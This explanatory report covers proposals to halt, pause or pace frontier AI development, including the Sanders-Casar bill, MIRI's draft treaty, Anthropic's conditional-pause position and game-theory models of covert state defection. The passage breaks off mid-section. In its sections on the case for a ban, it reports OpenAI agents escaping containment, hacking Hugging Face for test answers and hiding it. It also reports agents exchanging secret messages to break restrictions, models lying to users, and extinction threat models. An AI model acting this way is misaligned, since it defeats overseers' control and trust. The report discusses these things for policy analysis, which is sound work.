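# Public approval for a government halt to AI development, and the risk that states would secretly refuse to stop

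## What halting AI development would mean and who could order it

A halt to AI development is a government order, or an agreement between governments, that stops companies and state laboratories from building more capable AI systems. It may last for a set time, which is usually called a pause, or until certain conditions are met. Proposals for a halt concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. They would not affect navigation apps or hospital software that reads medical images.

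Campaigners brought the idea of halting AI development to a wide public in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies wanted development to slow down but not stop. Much of the argument is about other countries, because a government that halts its own industry gives something up and may not be able to tell for certain whether a rival that promised to do the same has stopped.

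### What goes into a frontier model

A trained model is a large file of numbers. To produce a frontier model, a company needs specialized chips, data centers that can power and cool many thousands of them at once, and researchers who know how to set up the training. The chips adjust the numbers during a training run that can last months.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, which amounts to compressing the information in it. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American developer.

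Regulators measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face added requirements once training passes 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a top AI chip of 2023 managed in practice, would take almost 800 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

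Governments can control some of these inputs far more easily than others. Chips are the easiest. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a government can require a license to export them, as the United States does for sales to China. Data centers need land and electricity, so the host state can inspect them or cut off their power. It can also forbid a company to start a training run, provided it knows about the run. Researchers are harder to control, because a law can bind their employer but cannot take away what they know, and they can move abroad. The finished model file is the hardest to control, because once a company has put it online for anyone to download, governments cannot retrieve the copies.

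AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research and development. Anthropic began to report this share for its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As the share rises, a developer needs fewer people to make the same progress, so a halt depends even more on controlling the hardware.

Training compute is a workable trigger for a law, but it has a known gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a very large run marks a model that deserves a regulator's attention, because developers have gained new capabilities through ever larger runs, and many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. It also advises regulators to update their thresholds and add other measures. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the research group Epoch AI explains why that has become urgent.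 When officials drafted the European act, it reports, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute. Developers now get much of their improvement from other processes, such as reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models, and the rules often don't count these. A halt based only on the size of pretraining runs would let a company go on improving its existing models.

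The European requirements let companies keep building AI as long as they meet certain duties. In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. A compulsory American halt would need a further act of government, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill before Congress that aims to impose one.

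### A ban, a pause, pacing and a rule on release

When people argue publicly about halting AI development, they conflate four kinds of rule. These rules would have quite different effects on a company that is, for example, two months into a four-month training run for a model expected to outperform everything it has sold so far.

A ban on superintelligence forbids a particular result, so who has to stop depends on how superintelligence is defined. It usually means AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind two of the best-known appeals, defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence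 Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which is a higher bar. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the bar higher still, at AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Inspectors cannot test a half-trained model against any of these definitions. Under the draft treaty, the parties would therefore presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization from its agency is aiming for superintelligence. Without such a clause, the company in the example might lawfully finish its training run by arguing that the model will not meet the definition, whereas the draft treaty would require it to stop as soon as the run exceeded the limits. A ban that officials can enforce thus tends to become a cap on large training runs, and a low enough cap would halt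 frontier AI development.

Under a temporary pause, a company stops its training run for a stated period, whatever the model might have become. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote that other research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. They suggested a compute threshold to identify the runs that had to stop. They also conceded that the coordination they hoped for would take longer than six months, which leaves open what should happen when a pause expires.

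Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company could continue a training run until it reached an agreed limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed such limits. According to Kaplan, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their systems to a set standard. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so a limit based on loss alone would miss capability gains from that stage, much as a limit on pretraining compute would.

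Under a rule on release, a company can finish training its model but may not sell it until the model passes a test. By August 2026 the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them across the industry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks such arrangements would in effect slow frontier development. They would probably slow launches, but a developer could still use an untested model internally to build the next one.

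### Stopping alone, stopping together, and refusing

Unilateral restraint means that a state or company stops or slows AI development regardless of what others do. Under conditional restraint, it does so only if named others verifiably do the same, so this approach depends entirely on knowing what rivals are doing. Verification here means any method the parties use to confirm that the others are keeping to the agreement, including inspections, technical checks and intelligence work.

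A government that does not want to stop AI development can refuse openly, by declaring that it will not join a halt or that it is leaving one. It can also refuse quietly, by continuing development while letting others believe it has stopped.

Three hypothetical countries with frontier AI companies, Arland, Berria and Corvia, attend a conference on a two-year halt. Arland signs and orders its companies to end their training runs. Its data centers keep running existing models for customers, but no new models appear. Berria publicly refuses to take part, so the other two know its position and can bargain with it, put pressure on it or resume training themselves. Corvia signs and gives its companies the same order as Arland, but then starts a covert project by moving three thousand chips and forty engineers into a hall that public records list as a weather-forecasting center. At the chip speed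 assumed earlier, the project would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months.

Arland and Corvia look alike from outside. Both governments signed, both shut down their companies' training runs, and both have data centers full of legitimate customers. Neither has released anything new, which would be true under a real halt or a competent covert project. If Arland stopped only on condition that Corvia did too, it does not know that Corvia has broken that condition.

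States can also mistake compliance for cheating. Suppose the hall really is used for weather forecasting. Arland's intelligence service may still see a new building full of computers and conclude that Corvia has cheated. Corvia would have trouble proving otherwise without letting inspectors in.

### Which countries and companies would have to stop

At the end of 2026 the United States and China matter most. The American developers that signed the September accord are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI; the sixth signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chip supplier. China's developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, Amodei ranked China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and called it the country most likely to pull ahead. He also observed that AI companies control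 the large data centers and know the most about using frontier models. A government that wanted a halt would therefore have to deal with only a few domestic companies, but it would rely on them to learn what to stop.

An American halt would stop a large share of the world's frontier AI work, but American law does not bind a laboratory in Beijing, which has its own staff and chips and can read published research. A Chinese halt would likewise leave American laboratories free to continue. Even if both countries stopped, some of the technology would remain available, because China encourages open models, which anyone can obtain and modify, as AFP reported in Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

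The leading AI developers could in theory slow down at any time, the Associated Press noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). Geo News reports that none of them is willing to risk doing so alone, with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at stake.

The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that a six-month pause would be too short for others to catch up. This holds if the leader is more than six months ahead, but it does not apply to a halt that lasts for years.

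### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The Institute published its open letter in March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom".

On October 22, 2025, the Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence. This time it called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until the public strongly supported going ahead and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. But in a comment that Hardin reproduces,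 Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They said they worried that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

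In September Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed him. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as "negative forces". China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The company heads want something milder than either of the Institute's appeals. Amodei thinks the pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their failings. He now thinks the extra time would be useful, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legal speed limits.

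There are three main positions. Some people think governments should ban the most dangerous AI development, with public support. Others think states and companies should slow down only if others verifiably do the same. A third group thinks they should continue developing AI. These groups disagree about four questions.

1. Would the public approve of a halt, and would approval be enough to bring one about and keep it in force?
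2. What does a state or a company gain by continuing while others stop?
3. Why have governments kept refusals of this kind secret in the past, and how did the secrets come out?
4. Could anyone find a covert AI project today?

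## The case for a government ban backed by the public

People who want governments to ban superintelligence argue that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing from it. They add that companies cannot stop by themselves, since each expects its rivals to continue. Only governments can make them all stop, and a government is unlikely to confront so rich an industry without the support of voters.

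President Trump holds the opposite view. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Why supporters think nobody would win

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In a Time essay that September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. He had explained his reasoning more fully in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). There he argues that engineers grow AI systems out of data rather than writing them line by line, so even the developers cannot follow what happens inside. He cites Amodei's estimate that people understand about three percent of it. Meanwhile, he says, the companies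 are making their systems as autonomous as they can. He argues that states base their security arrangements on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces. Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. In September 2026, Soares argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that the threat is real and that people must heed the warning signs immediately. Both men belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose governance team has drafted a treaty to put a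 ban into effect.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect attempts to control artificial superintelligence to fail, and they explain why in the introduction to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that training sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. A far more capable system whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to prevent them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Developers usually correct a fault after they have seen it, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest faults to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from the first failure.

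Supporters of a ban can point to an incident in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode is good evidence that developers cannot reliably make today's systems follow instructions. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, which nobody can safely test.

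The case for a ban does not depend on sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Scher and colleagues, who cite the survey, consider even a 10 percent risk unacceptable, because nuclear regulators and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

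More people can accept this version, but it gives up the claim that a lead in AI is worthless. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of extinction also sees a 90 percent chance of survival, perhaps with a large military or economic advantage. It has to decide whether that advantage justifies the risk, and governments with more to gain or more confidence in their engineers may decide differently from others.

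### Why companies cannot stop by themselves

AI companies have said they would stop if their systems became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and similar commitments that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. The senator's office says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments.

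Scher and colleagues argue that AI companies face a collective action problem. Even an executive worried about extinction may see no point in stopping, because competitors would build the same thing slightly later. Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part. A technical breakthrough would not remove the problem either. Miotti points out that if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, another company or country could still rush ahead without it.

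The sponsors of the American bill believe the public has a right to decide, and they also rely on it to supply the political force for a law that the industry and the president would resist. Sanders wants people in America and around the world to determine humanity's future, instead of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But even if voters have every right to decide, they may not supply that force, because they may care more about prices or jobs when they vote.

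Miotti thinks AI executives have told most politicians only about the technology's profits, and that recognition of the danger and the will to act on it are missing. He counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes outright prevention of superintelligence as the "common-sense response" to a risk of extinction.

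### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first is based on general ability. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The text they introduced three weeks later is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence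 ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second definition covers systems that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Europe uses the same threshold, but in the United States a company that reached it would have to stop.

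The pause would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, so the executive branch would largely control how long it lasts. A president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could also adjust the compute threshold as the technology changes, and would have complete access to companies' digital systems and data centers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models and the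 destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who violate or try to get around the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on working in the industry. The threat to individuals could matter more than fines would, because a frontier company might treat even a very large fine as a cost of business, while an engineer would be less willing to risk 20 years in prison for an employer.

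The last main part of the bill would commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using allied coordination and export controls to prevent its development anywhere. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic pause would not depend on these efforts, so the US would start with unilateral restraint and try to make it international.

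### The bill before and after the elections

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the bill little chance of passing before the November elections in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some groups that share the sponsors' worries also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary.

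Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

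The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day one", and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined the bill's sponsors in promoting it. Wilkins wrote on November 11 that the bill was gaining support but that more moderate Democrats had yet to decide. In early December, the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The party could pursue the goal in that headline with laws far weaker than a ban.

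A ban is still unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or a large number of Republicans break with him. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. If it passed both houses, Trump could veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house. A weaker version, perhaps with the new department but without the pause, has better prospects.

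### A treaty with numbers in it

The bill leaves the terms of any international agreement to diplomats. MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, sets out such terms article by article. It uses the demanding definition of superintelligence quoted earlier from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and applies the same presumption against anyone who exceeds the limits without permission.

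The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical agency under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the agency's director could tighten the limits for thirty days without asking either government.

The limits on training work as follows.

| Training compute | What the draft requires |
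|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report of code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, except for uses the agency exempts, such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

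The treaty's limit on training compute is low enough that it would have forbidden the training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the 10²⁵ at which the American bill's pause would begin. They would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in and leave a margin for error.

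The last row of the table covers existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall downloaded copies, but they could stop companies from substantially improving the models. The draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, which closes the gap left by rules that cover only pretraining.

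A limit on training would have little effect if people could train models on unmonitored chips. The draft therefore requires governments to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep their hardware, though owners of small clusters might have to move it to a larger data center and use it remotely.

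The sixteen-chip limit was derived from the training limits. Running efficiently, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted to go undeclared, would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. Ten times as many chips would reach the ceiling in about ten weeks. The three thousand chips in Corvia's supposed weather center, at the slower speed assumed for them earlier, would reach it in under ten days.

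### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on hardware become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is eight times the American bill's threshold. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

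Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar invention during a halt could make the limits too loose before inspectors knew about it.

The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips or ways to make them. An international body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the research that must stop. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

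Research restrictions are the hardest part of the plan to reconcile with a free society, and the plan itself describes them as normally a bad idea. Its main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979, a magazine's plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have brought the question to the Supreme Court, but the government dropped the case. AI research would be harder to contain than bomb design because the people who know the methods mostly work for private companies and have already published a great deal.

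By one estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to restricted research. Governments would interview them, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers.

### What would happen to countries that stayed out

Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, except in rare cases. Member countries could keep both, under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but the coalition could withdraw that access too.

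If a country outside the treaty began working toward superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other means of disrupting or slowing the work. The draft compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange and says states must treat it accordingly. This does not appear to rule out military force. A government that does not believe superintelligence is so dangerous would see a coalition threatening it over a computer program, so the treaty carries some risk of war even if it succeeds in preventing superintelligence.

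Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as an equal party to an agreement. One proposal is to copy Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons, where it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors.

### How its authors think the treaty could fail

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead in AI, causing losses for companies and financial markets, and exposing some secrets through inspections. They accept that it could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is more likely to concentrate power.

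They name two threats to the treaty once it is in force: countries that have not signed it and covert state-backed projects in countries that have. In late 2025 they thought that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but might appear as governments grasped what was at stake. Registers and inspections would give some assurance, but they might not be enough if a government deliberately undermined its own search for chips, as Corvia does in the earlier example.

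If treaty members suspected another member of running a covert project, their leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret superintelligence against the danger of ending the treaty and building one themselves. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the second option is pointless, since Arland's superintelligence would kill everyone as surely as Corvia's. It would tempt only leaders who think their own version might be safe. Many leaders probably do think so, so the treaty needs either very good inspections or a much wider belief than exists today that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it.

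The draft also reflects what AI models could do in August 2025. It leaves room for people to keep using existing models because those models did not then seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. It warns that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained it, which would be more invasive. Developers have since handed AI a growing share of their own research, so a treaty drafted now would probably need such controls from the start.

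Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable for now because so few companies make the necessary equipment. He warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible. He finds nuclear diplomacy encouraging because pessimists expected it to fail too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those four failures, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe a single failure would defeat it.

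### Whether the bill would ban AI that already exists

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. Casar told reporters that the bill covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. In support of the bill, its sponsors cite OpenAI agents that exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. If deceiving people is enough to make a system illegal, the ban may apply to products with millions of users.

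Press reports differ on how the bill treats these characteristics, which affects how far it reaches. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes one of them, a system's ability to modify itself, only as a warning sign. A warning sign would give the new department a reason to look more closely at a model, whereas the makers of a model with a banned trait could face prison.

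The sponsors have already answered part of the objection by changing the first definition. A system once qualified if it matched people across a broad range of tasks, but now it must beat them in most. It is still unclear which people and which tasks count. A model may outperform nearly everyone on written exams but fail at running a small shop for a year. Prosecutors would need an agreed list of domains and a way to score performance in them, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

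The second definition has the opposite weakness. Few people would deny that a system able to destroy humanity should be illegal, but a regulator would not want to test for that ability, and a positive result might come too late.

The rest of the bill gives supporters a better reply. The pause depends on a number that a company can calculate before training, and the licensing system that follows would let officials examine models case by case. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The objection is therefore strong against 20-year sentences based on the definition of superintelligence, but much weaker against the pause. Congress could fix the bill by tying the criminal penalties to exceeding a compute limit or defying an order from the department, much as the draft treaty does with its presumption.

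### What one country's ban can do

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's researchers agree that one country's halt would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Setting up a cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take longer than six months, so the bill's pause might outlast the American lead.

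Casar replies that voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it does not address China. Supporters also argue that a country that has already stopped its own companies can ask others to stop without looking as if it only wants to protect its lead, and that it can restrict exports of the chips and machines its rivals need. Miotti notes that, besides Nvidia and TSMC, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, which builds the lithography machines needed to make them. But China is developing its own chip industry, so this leverage will probably weaken.

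Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026, bills in both the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI. A British law would have practical effect because it would bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but it would not restrict AI development in China.

An American ban would still reduce the danger for a while if American companies are the closest to building superintelligence. After that, its value would depend on what China does, so some politicians and campaigners who take the danger seriously would begin by seeking an agreement with China. On the day the bill appeared, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had asked for an "enforceable,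 verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

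## The case for slowing down only if others verifiably do the same

Supporters of a conditional slowdown share many of the fears behind calls for a ban, but they doubt that one country or company can achieve much by stopping alone. Many of them work at frontier AI companies, so they know the technology well and have a lot of money at stake in the rules they propose.

### Why Anthropic wants the option of a pause

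Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out the position in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is about recursive self-improvement. In its full form, this means that an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. No system could do that at the time, but by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its model made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still chose the problems and decided which results to trust.

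Today's models occasionally misbehave. Favaro and Clark write that if models built their own successors, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control of the systems. They want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, because a slowdown would give researchers time to study the faults and governments time to adapt. Anthropic asked for the means to carry out a pause but did not propose to begin one, so Fortune (2026) overstated this by reporting that it was urging an industrywide pause.

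Favaro and Clark see little use in a pause by one company. It could start at once, but it would mainly change which company was in the lead. If less careful developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. An effective pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

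They expect this to be much harder than earlier arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many ordinary uses. They warn that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead. An agreement can therefore make cheating more valuable. In the earlier example, Corvia gains more from its covert project once Arland has ended its own training runs.

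Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if reliable checks existed and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a binding promise and has no date, though the company did commit to helping develop the checks.

The staff petition that followed in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for the same kind of tools. Its signers include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By early August it had 1,324 signers, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They say that society may need to buy time, but don't say that it needs to now. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. OpenAI supported the petition as a company, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*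 that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

### When stopping together is better than racing

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) disputes the common view that AI development is like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. If that view were right, every country would gain by continuing development regardless of what the others did, and no amount of checking would make a voluntary halt last. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

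He imagines a race between two countries, here called Arland and Corvia. If Arland builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If Corvia builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. Now suppose Arland scores a future it leads at 100, one Corvia leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives Arland these average results.

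| | Corvia stops | Corvia continues |
|---|---|---|
| Arland stops | 63 | 16 |
| Arland continues | 50 | 33 |

Arland does better by stopping if Corvia stops, and by continuing if Corvia continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Arland can't be sure what Corvia is doing, but with these scores it should stop if it thinks there is at least a 57 percent chance that Corvia really has. Inspections would not have to be perfect to give it that much confidence.

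The result depends on how much Arland would dislike a world led by Corvia. If it scores that world at zero and a shared one at 50, stopping together is worth 45, less than the 50 it gets by racing ahead alone. Arland would then cheat even if certain that Corvia had stopped. Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger would also continue regardless. But he thinks pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since two governments that expect each other to cheat will both keep going.

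### Amodei's three steps

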